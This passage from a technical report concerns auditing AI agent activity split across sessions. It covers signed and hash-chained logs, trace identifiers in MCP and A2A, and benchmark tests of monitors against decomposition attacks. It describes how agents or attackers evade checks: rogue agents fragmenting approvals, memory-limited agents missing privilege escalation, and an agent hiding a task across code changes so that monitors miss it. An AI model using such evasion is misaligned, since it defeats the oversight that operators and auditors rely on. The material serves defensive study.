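The guide covers splitting under memory poisoning. In a scenario called "Context Window Exploitation", an attacker spreads interactions over several sessions. Because the agent's memory is limited, it fails to recognise an attempt to gain higher privileges, and the attacker gains administrator access. The logs could still be perfect, and an auditor who combined the logs from those sessions might see the whole attempt.

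OWASP's advice on memory doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. The guide recommends isolating sessions and limiting how long an agent's memory lasts. There are good reasons for this, such as preventing one user's false data from affecting another. But an agent that forgets Monday's session can't connect it with Tuesday's, which makes the stored logs more important.

A scenario under "rogue agents" is even closer to the outing. In it, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with lower privileges and uses the fragmented approvals to avoid a manual check.

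Huang and colleagues list 57 threats to MCP systems and assign each to a STRIDE category. They assign only one to repudiation, "Insufficient Auditability", which they describe as weak or missing logs on an MCP server. Most of the others are tampering or information disclosure. This shows how little attention repudiation gets, but not that it is rare in practice, since nobody counted incidents and the paper is mainly about malicious tool descriptions. They also list MCP's lack of session management, which makes calls harder to group, but they assign it to information disclosure.

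Three of the 38 threats in Shen and colleagues' catalogue are labelled as repudiation. The only one with no other label, "Invisible Agent Activity", again concerns missing logs. An attacker who acts through an agent may leave no evidence unless somebody has added logging separately. None of the five security tools Shen and colleagues evaluated covered this threat.

The other two can support a denial. In a replay attack, someone captures and reuses a user's session token, so a user who denies making a call may be telling the truth. In a "rug pull", the operator of a tool server changes a tool's description or behaviour after people have accepted it. If the clerk approved a tool that fetched quotes, and the supplier later changed it into one that made bookings, the clerk's statement "I only asked for quotes" is true. To check this, an auditor needs both the call and the tool's description as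 it stood on 28 September.

Shen and colleagues also describe harm that comes from combining harmless parts. An agent might put together a name, a location and a schedule from different tools and reveal something private. They classify this as information disclosure, not repudiation, although whoever collected the three facts could deny having wanted the combination.

### How signatures work

The catalogues repeatedly recommend signed or tamper-evident logs. A digital signature uses two related keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Software calculates the signature from the private key and the text of an entry, and anybody with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If somebody changes the lunch from £160 to £60, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

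A signed request is stronger evidence than one sent with only an API key. The firm sends its API key to the provider with each request, so if it later denies a request, the provider can only produce its own log, and the firm could accuse the provider of making up the entry. The provider can't make up a signed request, because it has never had the firm's private key.

An auditor has to check what the signature covers. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens for which the agent signs the type of request, the address it is sent to, the time and a number used only once. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the private key. But a signature over those four items would prove only that the firm's assistant contacted the coach company's booking service at a certain time. To prove that the assistant ordered a £220 coach, the signature must also cover the text of the request.

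It also matters who holds the private key. If the application holds a key for every employee, it can sign in the clerk's name without the clerk being there. The signature would then be good evidence against the firm but not against the clerk. For the signature to be good evidence against the clerk, the key should be on a device that only the clerk controls.

### How hash chains work

A signature protects one entry. To protect the order of entries and detect deletions, a log can use a hash function, written H (not the H used for the auditor's judgement of harm in the previous section). A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash.

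In a hash chain, each new hash depends on the one before:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is the hash stored with it, and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. For the outing, starting from an agreed value h_0, the chain is:

```
h_1 = H(h_0 || coach, £220)
h_2 = H(h_1 || room,  £190)
h_3 = H(h_2 || lunch, £160)
```

Suppose somebody later changes the room entry to £90. H now gives a different value for h_2, and therefore for h_3. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored hashes. Deleting the room entry has the same effect, because the lunch entry then follows the wrong hash.

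A person who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To make this detectable, the firm can send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, every evening. If the auditor received h_3 on 30 September, nobody can go back in October and alter the three bookings without producing a different final hash. The outside copy also shows whether somebody has cut off the end of the log. If somebody removed the lunch entry, the chain would still be valid up to h_2, but it wouldn't reach h_3.

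Firms need this protection against their own staff and software as well as intruders. Ditz and colleagues point out that bribed or coerced employees could hide forbidden operations if they can edit log files, and so could an AI system with the same access. A hash chain lets somebody notice an edit but doesn't prevent it.

### How Merkle trees work

Checking an early entry in a long chain is laborious. With a million entries, an auditor who holds only the final hash may have to recalculate almost the entire chain and see everyone else's entries along the way. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash is left, called the root. With four entries, it looks like this:

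```
a  = H(e_1)      b  = H(e_2)      c = H(e_3)      d = H(e_4)
ab = H(a || b)   cd = H(c || d)
root = H(ab || cd)
```

Suppose the auditor has the root, and the caterer wants to prove that the lunch, e_3, is in its log. The caterer supplies the lunch entry and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor calculates c from the entry, then cd from c and d, then the root from ab and cd. If the result matches the root the auditor already had, the lunch was in the log when the caterer published that root.

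Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes per hash, a common size, the proof is about 640 bytes. The caterer can give it to the auditor without showing what its other customers ate.

### What these methods leave open

Suppose the clerk's own device signs each request, the application chains its entries, and an outside auditor receives the latest hash every evening. The clerk can then plausibly deny making the bookings only by claiming that somebody else got hold of the device or its key. The firm can't claim that somebody added the entries later.

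The clerk could accept all this and still say that the bookings were for different events, because the signatures, the chain and the Merkle root don't show whether the bookings belonged to one outing. The signatures prove three separate requests. The chain proves the order in which the application recorded them, but it links each entry to the previous one whether or not they are related, and hundreds of other employees' entries may lie between the coach and the lunch. The root of a Merkle tree covers all three bookings and everything else in the log.

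Signed logs don't show intent either. If hidden text on a web page caused the agent to book the coach, a signed log will hold an authentic record of a booking the clerk never wanted.

The firm could reduce the room for denial by requiring the clerk to sign a statement of each booking's purpose. The log could then prove what purpose the clerk stated. A dishonest clerk could still write "site visit" for the coach, but the auditor could check that specific false statement against the site's visitor book.

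### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains. If the application books the lunch without recording it, the chain will link the coach entry directly to the room entry and then to the next day's work, and every hash will be correct.

Sequence numbers can expose some of these gaps. If the application numbers every call before sending it, and the log goes from 5,340 to 5,342, the auditor knows that call 5,341 is missing. This works only if calls can't bypass the part of the system that assigns the numbers. If the clerk orders lunch through a personal chat account, the firm's application never assigns a number, so there is no gap. The auditor also can't detect a missing call at the end of the log without knowing how many calls there should be.

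An independent second log can reveal calls that the application never numbered. For example, the caterer's server will have recorded a lunch for £160, and the auditor can compare the caterer's list with the firm's. Similarly, if the AI provider contacts a tool server directly and the application fails to record the call, the provider's log may still contain it.

The second log has to be independent in practice. If the application writes one copy of its log to its own disk and sends another to an archive, neither copy will include the lunch. An agent that writes its own log creates a similar problem, as does OWASP's logging agent, which an attacker could manipulate into removing entries. Shen and colleagues recommend a gateway that sits between agents and tools and logs every call. This takes the record out of the agent's control, but only for calls that go through the gateway.

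Two logs also have to be comparable. Otsuka and colleagues report that organisations have not yet widely adopted a common format for audit logs. If the firm's log and the caterer's share only a date and a price, and there were two £160 lunches that day, the auditor can't tell which one the clerk ordered.

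## What must each record carry so that separate calls can be joined?

The auditor could tell the two £160 lunches apart if the firm's log and the caterer's both held the same reference number for each order. Software engineers have a standard way to give every step of a job such a number, which they use to find faults and delays in systems with many parts. An auditor can use it too if, before the job ran, someone set up each component to record the numbers.

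### Five identifiers

Engineers call one timed operation, such as a single tool call, a span. Each span has its own identifier and usually records its parent, the span that led to it. A log entry may need up to five identifiers. They are shown here for the invoice job, in which the clerk's one request led to three model calls and two tool calls.

| Identifier | What it marks | In the invoice job |
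|---|---|---|
| Span | One operation | Sending the email |
| Parent | The operation that led to it | The clerk's request |
| Trace | Everything that followed from one request | All five calls |
| Conversation or session | Several requests in one chat | Chat 0417 |
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose authority the call was made | The clerk, or the firm |

A trace covers a fairly short stretch of work. W3C's web standard *Trace Context* (2021) describes it as the events that result from a single logical operation, such as somebody pressing a button on a website. The clerk who booked the coach, the room and the lunch in three chats on three different days therefore created three traces in three sessions. Of the five identifiers, only the principal is the same for all three bookings.

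### The traceparent header

The W3C standard defines a line of text called traceparent, which a program attaches to each request it sends. Here is one of the standard's own examples:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

It has four fields, separated by hyphens and written in hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f).

| Field | Digits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 2 | The version of the format, currently 00 |
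| trace-id | 32 | The trace, which stays the same from call to call |
| parent-id | 16 | The caller's own span |
| trace-flags | 2 | 01 if the caller may have recorded this call, 00 if it did not |

A program that receives a request without this line creates a new trace-id. If the line is there, the program keeps the trace-id, replaces the parent-id with the identifier of its own current operation, and attaches the updated line to any request it sends. For example, when the accounts server requests the clerk's invoice from a database, the database receives the same trace-id, with the accounts server's span as the parent. An auditor who has all the logs can follow the parent-ids back to the clerk's request.

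Two other fields can travel with traceparent. The tracestate field carries details for particular tracing products, and the baggage field carries any other values an application passes along. W3C forbids tracing vendors from putting personal information in traceparent or tracestate. An auditor can use traceparent to connect an email to a request, but still needs the application's log to find out that the request came from clerk07.

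OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies software for collecting traces and publishes standard names for the fields in them, so that one program doesn't write "user" where another writes "uid". Its conventions for generative AI, which it still marked as in development in 2025, include names for the model, the token counts, the provider's response identifier, the tool call and the conversation. An application could put its session number, 0417, in the conversation field, so that a search for 0417 would find every trace from the same chat.

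### Does MCP carry trace context?

The current version of MCP has a place for these identifiers but doesn't require them. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lets each message include a `_meta` section for additional information and reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` there for tracing. When these fields are present, their values must follow the W3C formats. A server must reject a request that lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities, but a request without trace fields is valid.

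Some software was already sending trace identifiers this way, following OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP proposal behind the change says its main aim was to standardize the spelling of the field names. If one program wrote "traceparent" and another expected a longer name with a prefix, their logs would not join.

For the clerk's email to appear in one trace, the application has to send the identifier and the mail server's operator has to record it. The kits that developers use to build MCP software don't guarantee either. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby kit passes the trace fields through unchanged but leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system. Kludex (2026) proposed a change to the Python kit that creates one span when the client sends a call and another when the server handles it, but the kit records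 them only if the developer has set up OpenTelemetry. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, says in its documentation that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default. A firm that has upgraded to the latest version of MCP may therefore still have no joined traces.

An auditor can't rely on the network connection to join calls. The MCP specification warns servers not to treat an open connection as a conversation, because a client may send unrelated requests over it. MCP's old session identifier was also unreliable, since servers didn't have to assign one even before the July 2026 revision removed it (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*).

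The handles that replaced sessions could help in some cases. A Model Context Protocol blog post gives the example of a basket_id for a shopping basket. If a travel company gave the outing one basket, and the assistant used it on all three days, the basket_id would join bookings that share no trace or session. But an application that redacts tool inputs will also delete the handle from its log.

### One job rebuilt from four logs

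Suppose a second clerk asked the office assistant for a different invoice at the same moment as the first, and nobody kept the text of any call. These are the logs of both jobs without shared identifiers:

```
application      09:14:04  clerk07  session 0417  request
                 09:14:04  clerk12  session 0418  request
provider         09:14:05  firm-4410  msg_01Q3
                 09:14:05  firm-4410  msg_01Q4
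                 09:14:07  firm-4410  msg_01Q7
                 09:14:07  firm-4410  msg_01Q8
                 09:14:09  firm-4410  msg_01QB
                 09:14:09  firm-4410  msg_01QC
accounts server  09:14:06  office-assistant 2.3  find_invoice
                 09:14:06  office-assistant 2.3  find_invoice
mail server      09:14:08  office-assistant 2.3  send_email
                 09:14:08  office-assistant 2.3  send_email
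```

Each job had five calls, and for each call the auditor has two entries that could belong to either clerk. The auditor could therefore divide the entries in 2⁵, or 32, ways, only one of which is right. With three clerks there would be 6⁵, or 7,776. Unless both clerks had asked for the same thing, the text would have helped, because the provider's last entry for each clerk would contain nearly the whole job.

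With identifiers, the application's log could contain this record, in which the identifiers are shortened:

```
trace 4bf9...4736    user clerk07    session 0417

span  parent  operation        matching entry
a1    none    clerk's request
b1    a1      model call       provider, msg_01Q3
b2    a1      find_invoice     accounts server, parent b2
b3    a1      model call       provider, msg_01Q7
b4    a1      send_email       mail server, parent b4
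b5    a1      model call       provider, msg_01QB
```

The application sent traceparent to the two tool servers inside the MCP messages, and they stored it. The provider returns an identifier with every response, so the application only had to record that identifier and didn't need the provider to store traceparent. Many applications could start recording these identifiers today, which would let an auditor ask the provider for msg_01Q7, if the provider still has it.

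The joined record also gives a reliable order, because the application timestamped all five calls with one clock. If the mail server's clock were three seconds slow, its log would show the email being sent before the model call that triggered it.

Missing entries also become easier to notice. If the application has span b4 but the mail server has no entry with that parent, then either the call never arrived or the mail server failed to record it. If the mail server has an entry whose parent doesn't appear in the application's log, the application has probably lost a record. This is a good reason to record a span at each end of a call, as in the Python change, even though the two spans look like duplicates.

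### When one session writes a file and another reads it

On Monday, the clerk asks the assistant to list who is coming to the outing and what they can't eat, and the assistant saves the list as outing.txt. On Tuesday, in a new chat, the clerk asks it to order lunch for everyone on the list. The Tuesday session depends on Monday's, but the two have different session numbers and trace-ids. If a colleague asks for the order instead, the user is different too.

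The file name connects them, but not very well. Somebody might have edited the list on Monday evening, or replaced it with another file of the same name. What the auditor needs is a record of the file's origin, or provenance, that covers the particular version the assistant read on Tuesday:

```
write   Mon 10:02  outing.txt  hash 7d1e...  clerk07  session 0352
                   made from: attendance.xlsx, hash c40b...
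read    Tue 11:30  outing.txt  hash 7d1e...  clerk12  session 0369
```

The hash is the same in both entries, so the assistant read exactly what the Monday session wrote. If the hashes differed, the auditor could look for another write in between. The "made from" line lets the auditor go back one more step, to the spreadsheet that supplied the names.

Zhang and colleagues recommend similar records for detecting prompt injection. They would log the identifier of each document that an application retrieves, a hash of the retrieved passage, and the document's source, author and age. They would also record whether an agent's intermediate output becomes input for later reasoning or another tool call. They note that such reuse isn't malicious in itself, though it can spread malicious content through a system. The same records would let an auditor connect the lunch order to the list, and would work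 equally well for a draft email, a calendar entry, a database row or an agent's stored memory.

Hashes match only exact copies. If the clerk reads the list on screen and types the names into a new chat, the text will have a new hash and no recorded origin. The auditor then has to compare the names directly.

### The fields in Secure MCP

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension called Secure MCP that would make much of this information part of the protocol. Each tool call would carry a "security context", and each audit entry would include a copy. The right-hand column below shows how the main fields might look for the coach booking.

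| What the auditor wants to know | Secure MCP fields | The coach |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | timestamp, signedAt | 28 September, 10:15 |
| Which job was it part of? | sessionId, taskId, callChainId | Session 0352, with a task number and a chain number |
| On whose authority? | agentId, subjectId, delegatorChain | The clerk, then the office assistant |
| What did the tool do? | toolId, actionCode, resultSummary | Booked a coach for £220 |
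| Which rules applied? | policyRef, policyDecision, obligations | Travel policy, permitted, no conditions |
| How sensitive was it? | requestedSensitivityLevel, appliedSensitivityLevel | Internal |
| Is the entry genuine? | signature, signedBy, hashAlgo | Signed by the coach company |

The call chain identifier is meant to stay with a user's task as it passes between agents and tools, much like a trace-id. The delegator chain lists everyone in the line of authority, from the person to the agent making the call. Ordinary traces lack this list, which would settle many disputes about whether the clerk or an agent made a booking. The policy decision fields are also useful because they let an auditor see which rule allowed a call.

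Secure MCP wouldn't join the three bookings by itself. The clerk made three requests in three chats, so the assistant would probably create three call chains. A policy engine, which decides whether to allow each call, would allow all three unless somebody had written a rule about running totals. But the auditor could search for every chain that begins with clerk07.

The level of detail also depends on the tool. In one example in the paper, the settings for a sales database require the operator to keep summaries of each call's parameters and result for at least 365 days. A summary that read "coach booked, £220" would omit the date and number of seats, which could show whether the coach was for the outing.

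Hou and colleagues support their Secure MCP design with a worked example and a list of the risks each part should reduce, but not with a measured trial. The design relies on a central registry that assigns a 32-character code to each user, agent, server and resource. A single firm could probably run such a registry for its own tools, but getting a coach company, a caterer and a model provider to join the same one would be much harder.

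### The case for one stream

Even well-designed entries are hard to use if every component keeps its own log in its own format and somebody has to request each one. Zhang and colleagues argue that an application should collect signals from its inputs, its retrieved documents and its agents' intermediate outputs in "a unified telemetry stream". (Telemetry is data that software sends out about its own operation.)

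In one of their examples, a document planted to mislead a model may appear near the top of the search results in many unrelated sessions. It looks like an ordinary result in any one session, so somebody has to count across sessions to notice the pattern. That is far easier if all the searches are in one place. Having the records together would also help an auditor add up a month of small bookings.

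Zhang and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they don't measure how much a single stream improves detection. A single stream also gives an intruder a single target, and they include tampering with telemetry among the attacks they consider. The firm can reduce this risk by signing and chaining the entries, as described earlier. It should also leave the original logs where they are, since a supplier's own copy is independent of the firm's stream.

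MCP's maintainers are moving towards general tracing systems too. The July revision discourages new use of MCP's built-in logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records. In the final release post, the maintainers promise to keep the old feature working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A firm that relies on it should make sure something else is recording tool calls before that period ends.

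### An identifier from the caller is only a claim

An auditor can't assume that the identifiers are accurate, because the program that calls a server chooses the trace-id it sends. It can send a new one with each call, so that one job looks like several, or reuse another program's, so that unrelated calls look like one job. W3C warns that an attacker could forge trace-ids that collide with genuine ones and make monitoring data unusable. MCP's specification similarly advises against relying on a client's name and version for security decisions, because the client reports them itself and the protocol doesn't verify them.

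The firm's application generates the trace-id, not the clerk. The identifier is therefore good evidence for the firm's own auditor when investigating the clerk, provided that the clerk can't alter the application. It is weaker evidence for a coach company with a complaint about the firm, because the firm's own software supplied it.

A missing link doesn't prove much either. W3C allows a service to discard the incoming trace-id and start a new trace, for example to hide from outsiders which requests belong together, but it asks vendors to do this as little as possible. If the coach company does this, its entries will lose their link to the firm's for a legitimate reason.

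### What a study of the A2A protocol found

The problem gets worse when agents from different organisations work together. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and transferred to the Linux Foundation two months later, lets one agent hand a task to another without seeing how the other does it. The clerk's assistant might ask a travel agency's agent to arrange a coach, and that agent might pass the request to the coach company's agent.

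In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification. They used AI models to turn its text into 929 formal statements, and then into a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in and 76 steps between them. They searched this map for harmful sequences that remain possible even when everyone follows all the rules and turns on all the optional protections. The search produced 17 candidates, and an automated check accepted 16. The researchers reviewed those 16 by hand, confirming 11 and rejecting four as false alarms and one as a duplicate. They reviewed only what the search had found, so there may be other flaws.

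A2A has a confirmed flaw in its context identifier, which groups tasks into a continuing conversation. A2A links each task to the authenticated client that created it, but the context has no owner, so any authenticated client that knows the identifier can add a task to somebody else's conversation. Lotfi and colleagues mainly worry that the intruder could learn what the conversation contains or plant false information in it. The flaw also means that two entries with the same context identifier may come from unrelated clients, so an auditor who groups the log by context could blame the clerk for a stranger's request.

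Another flaw is that each agent learns the identity only of the agent that called it directly, so delegation has no chain of custody. The coach company's agent knows that the travel agency called, but the protocol doesn't pass on that the clerk's firm asked the agency, or that the clerk asked the firm. If the coach company's agent needs a password or other authorisation, its request goes back along the chain without naming who made it. The clerk receives a request that appears to come from the office assistant, and can't use the protocol to check where it started.

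These are gaps in the specification, and an operator could close some of them with its own checks. The study didn't count how many A2A systems have done so. The researchers reported both flaws to the maintainers, whose steering committee is working with them on changes.

### Identifiers that the server issues and checks

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server should store the authenticated creator of each context and refuse calls from anybody else, unless the owner has agreed to share it. For the travel agency, this would look something like the following:

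```
issue   context 5c21  owner: firm-4410
call    context 5c21  login: firm-4410   accepted, logged
call    context 5c21  login: firm-8832   refused, logged
```

The context identifier is now better evidence, since every accepted call in the group came from a client with the right login. A call made with a stolen login would still be accepted. MCP's server-made handles need the same login check on every use, because without it a basket number is weak evidence of who used the basket.

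For delegation, the proposal is a signed token that travels with the task and lists the originator and each agent in the chain. The coach company could then record the firm as well as the travel agency. Each credential would also work only for its intended service and only when the right agent presented it, so an agent in the middle couldn't keep and reuse it.

Lotfi and colleagues tested both ideas on formal models of the protocol, using software that searches for sequences of steps that break a stated requirement. The software found such sequences under the existing rules, but the requirements held once the researchers added the proposed fixes. This is good evidence that the designs are sound, though a real server could still implement them badly. All the agents in a chain also have to take part. If the travel agency's agent drops the token, the coach company again knows only its immediate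 caller, so the researchers want the protocol to require every agent to pass the token on.

A server that issues its own identifiers should still record the ones the client sends, in a separate field. An honest firm can use the trace-id it sent to find its own calls in the supplier's log. If a dishonest firm sends a false trace-id, the log holds a specific claim that an auditor can test.

Binding an identifier to a login keeps other people's calls out of the clerk's group, but the clerk can still split their own calls across groups by opening a new conversation, with a new valid identifier, for each booking. The auditor can then join the conversations by their common owner, as long as the login identifies the clerk and not the whole firm. Accounts that share no identifier are harder to join, and a later section covers them.

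### How sampling breaks a job apart

Busy systems often record only some of their calls to save money, a practice called sampling. Suppose a firm keeps 10% of log entries. If each component samples each call independently, the chance of keeping all five calls of the invoice job is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the firm samples whole traces instead, it keeps all five one time in ten. Both methods keep an average of half an entry per job, so storage costs the same.

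| Entries kept from a five-call job | Calls sampled independently | Whole traces sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 90% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.045% | 0 |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

Independent sampling keeps at least one entry from 41% of jobs, compared with 10% for whole-trace sampling, so it would be better for estimating how many jobs used the mail tool. But for most of the jobs it sampled, the auditor would have only one entry and could not tell what the job was for.

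The last field of traceparent contains a flag that helps components keep or drop the same traces. The application sets the flag to 01 if it is recording, and the tool servers should normally follow the flag, although W3C treats it as a recommendation. Components can also base the decision on the trace-id. If they all keep the traces whose random number falls in the same tenth of the range, they will make the same choice without communicating.

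Sampling whole traces is still not enough for the outing. The three bookings are three traces, so keeping one trace in ten would preserve all three only one time in 1,000. The firm could instead sample by user and keep everything that one clerk in ten does. That would preserve the whole outing one time in ten, but leave no record of the other nine clerks. Some systems wait until a call has finished and keep it only if it was slow or had an unusual result. This helps find faults, but the calls in a split task look ordinary, so this method would tend to discard the entries an auditor needs.

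Keeping every basic entry is therefore better for an audit than sampling them. W3C warns that recording every request can be too expensive on busy systems, but most firms make far fewer AI calls than a large website receives requests. An entry with the time, the user, the tool and the five identifiers takes up less than a kilobyte. A firm that made a million calls a day could store a year of these entries in about 365 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

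## How well do monitors that read a whole session work?

Even if a firm keeps every log entry and joins the entries correctly, somebody still needs to read them together. People can't read millions of sessions, so AI providers and their customers use monitors. A monitor that reads all three bookings for the outing together might detect that they total £570. Monitors can read entries together in at least four ways, which differ in cost, speed and the tasks they are likely to miss.

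### Rereading the conversation at each turn

The most direct method is to give the monitor the whole conversation every time somebody adds to it. If the clerk makes all three bookings in one chat, it works like this:

1. The clerk asks for the coach. The monitor reads that request and returns a low suspicion score.
2. The clerk asks for the room. The monitor reads both requests and returns a new score.
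3. The clerk asks for the lunch. The monitor reads all three, and if the score reaches a set threshold, the software blocks the booking or alerts somebody.

The monitor has the full text and can act before the third booking goes through, but it rereads the earlier messages at every call. A session with 100 calls of 500 tokens each contains 50,000 tokens, but the monitor reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 2,525,000. Pramod and colleagues note that the cost grows with the square of the number of messages, although a monitor can save money by scoring only the agent's messages.

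### Summarising first

In hierarchical summarisation, one model writes a short summary of each interaction, then a model reads all the summaries together and judges the overall pattern. For the outing, the summaries might be "booked a 40-seat coach for 9 October, £220" and two similar lines. The system reads each call only once, but it can't give a verdict until it has collected the summaries, perhaps at the end of the session or the day. It is therefore better suited to audits than to blocking. It also relies on the summaries keeping the relevant details. If the first model writes only "arranged transport", the price can't be included in a total.

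### Keeping a running score

A monitor can also score each call separately and keep a running total. The usual rule is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

```
S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - k)
```

Here x_t is the suspicion score of call t, k is an allowance for ordinary calls, and S_t is the running total, which starts at zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Suppose scores go from 1 to 10, k and h are both 5, and five calls score 2, 7, 4, 7 and 7.

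| Call | Score x | x − k | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | +2 | 5 (alarm) |

A monitor that flagged only individual scores of 8 or more would have missed this session. The zero in the formula prevents harmless calls from offsetting later suspicious ones. Without it, fifty calls that each scored 2 would take the total to −150, and it would take 75 calls with a score of 7 to return to zero.

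This method takes little compute and memory, because the monitor reads each call once and stores one number per session. How soon it raises an alarm depends on how suspicious the calls are. It raises one on the third call if each call scores 7, but never if each scores 4, however many calls there are.

### Keeping a ledger

A ledger records what the system has supplied so far, not how suspicious each request looked:

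```
event       supplied   price   total
9 October   coach      £220    £220
9 October   room       £190    £410
9 October   lunch      £160    £570   over the £500 limit
```

Before the assistant makes each booking, the software adds a line and compares the total with the limit, so it can stop the lunch even if none of the three requests looks suspicious.

But somebody has to decide beforehand what to record and which combinations matter. A ledger of prices would not have prevented the spa booking in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where the problem was the combination of a hot tub and a pregnancy. The software also has to identify all three bookings as being for the same event.

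In a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, which Pramod and colleagues cite, an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a software project. Monitors that were simply given more of the history missed the task, but one that tracked the build-up of suspicious steps caught it. That monitor recorded suspicion rather than things supplied, so it falls somewhere between a running score and a ledger.

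The following table compares the four methods for the session of 100 calls, assuming that each summary is 50 tokens long and that the monitor reads a ledger averaging 200 tokens with each call.

| Method | Tokens read | Earliest alarm | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 2,525,000 | At any call | Clues buried in a long conversation |
| Summaries | 55,000 | After the summaries are collected | Details that the summaries leave out |
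| Running score | 50,000 | When enough suspicion has built up | Tasks in which every call looks harmless |
| Ledger | 70,000 | At the call that completes a listed combination | Combinations for which nobody wrote a rule |

### Tests of rereading on split tasks

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested a monitor that rereads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that the user means harm, and stops the session if the estimate passes a threshold. They built their test set, DecomposedHarm, by splitting harmful tasks for AI agents into requests that seemed harmless, and had people check the results. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen's team tried ten models as monitors, and a small model with a carefully written prompt did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Pratap, Kasyap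 and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give the monitor's reported success rate as 93%.

The scoring was lenient about timing. A monitor got full credit for flagging any request up to the one that made the harmful goal achievable, even the first.

Those results came from models that are now more than a year old. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published a larger test using the 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from DecomposedHarm. These tasks contained only the user's messages, so an open-weight Google model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and made up the results of its tool calls. Monitors then gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

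The researchers also made a harder version of the 582 harmful tasks by inserting an unrelated harmless request, with a probability of one half, between each pair of harmful requests. The table shows how four monitors running on Gemma 4 did on both versions together, at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless tasks.

| What the monitor does | Harmful tasks flagged | Harmful tasks flagged at the right time |
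|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| Rereads everything and judges the overall intention | 96% | 17% |
| Rereads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out revealing quotes, then judges the quotes | 93% | 50% |

"The right time" means that the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The two columns can use different thresholds, since the researchers chose the best one for each.

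Rereading cuts the share of harmful tasks missed from 22% to between 4% and 6%. But the monitor that read one message at a time already caught 78%, as the first row shows. If no message had shown the task's purpose, that monitor should have done little better than chance, so many of these tasks must contain at least one message that looks harmful by itself. In one, the agent emails a company's employees to get their passwords, which is recognizable as harmful with little context. The benchmark is therefore easier than a task like the outing, where each booking is ordinary.

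The unrelated requests made little difference. The share of harmful tasks that the monitors flagged fell by one to five percentage points when they ran on Gemma 4 and by two to five points when they ran on Qwen3.6, a model from Alibaba.

Pramod and colleagues also reran nine of Chen and colleagues' prompts. With five of them, Gemma 4 flagged 93% to 95% of harmful tasks. With the other four, it gave the highest possible score to so many harmless tasks that no threshold could keep false alarms within 10%. All four contained worked examples, and such prompts had been among the best in 2025. A firm that changes models may therefore need to retest prompts that worked well with the old one.

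A monitor's performance also depends on how finely it scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave a single whole-number score each time, whereas the results above used the average of five scores. When it reread everything and judged the overall intention, a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless tasks, exceeding the limit. A threshold of 10 flagged no harmless tasks but caught only 55% of the harmful ones.

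Asking the monitor to reason step by step was mostly not worth the money. With Qwen3.6, it multiplied the length of the output by 38 to 113 and made the monitor slightly worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. With Gemma 4, it made the monitor slightly better at this.

The main weakness of this evidence is that one model, which had been told the harmful goal, wrote all the agents' messages, so they might contain clues that real sessions lack. To check this, the researchers had Gemma 4 write 50 of the harmful tasks again without telling it the goal. The monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, so clues of this kind probably didn't matter much.

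### Early flags and refusals

The monitor that judged overall intention caught the most tasks but had the worst timing in the table, because it usually flagged too early. Often it flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. The researchers examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message that the agent had not yet sent, two were for steps that were already harmful, and one was plainly a mistake.

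Early flags are a problem for a provider that blocks sessions automatically, because it may cut people off before they have done anything wrong. They matter much less to an auditor who reads the session a week later to find out whether it contained misuse.

Monitors also often flag sessions in which the agent refused to do harm. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful tasks in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models. The monitor that judged overall intention flagged more than 80% on nearly every model, and on most models it gave the refusal an average score of at least 8 out of 10. It apparently treated a message like "I can't help, because this looks like fraud" as confirmation that the session was about fraud. An auditor may want to know about failed attempts, but should keep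 them separate from completed harm.

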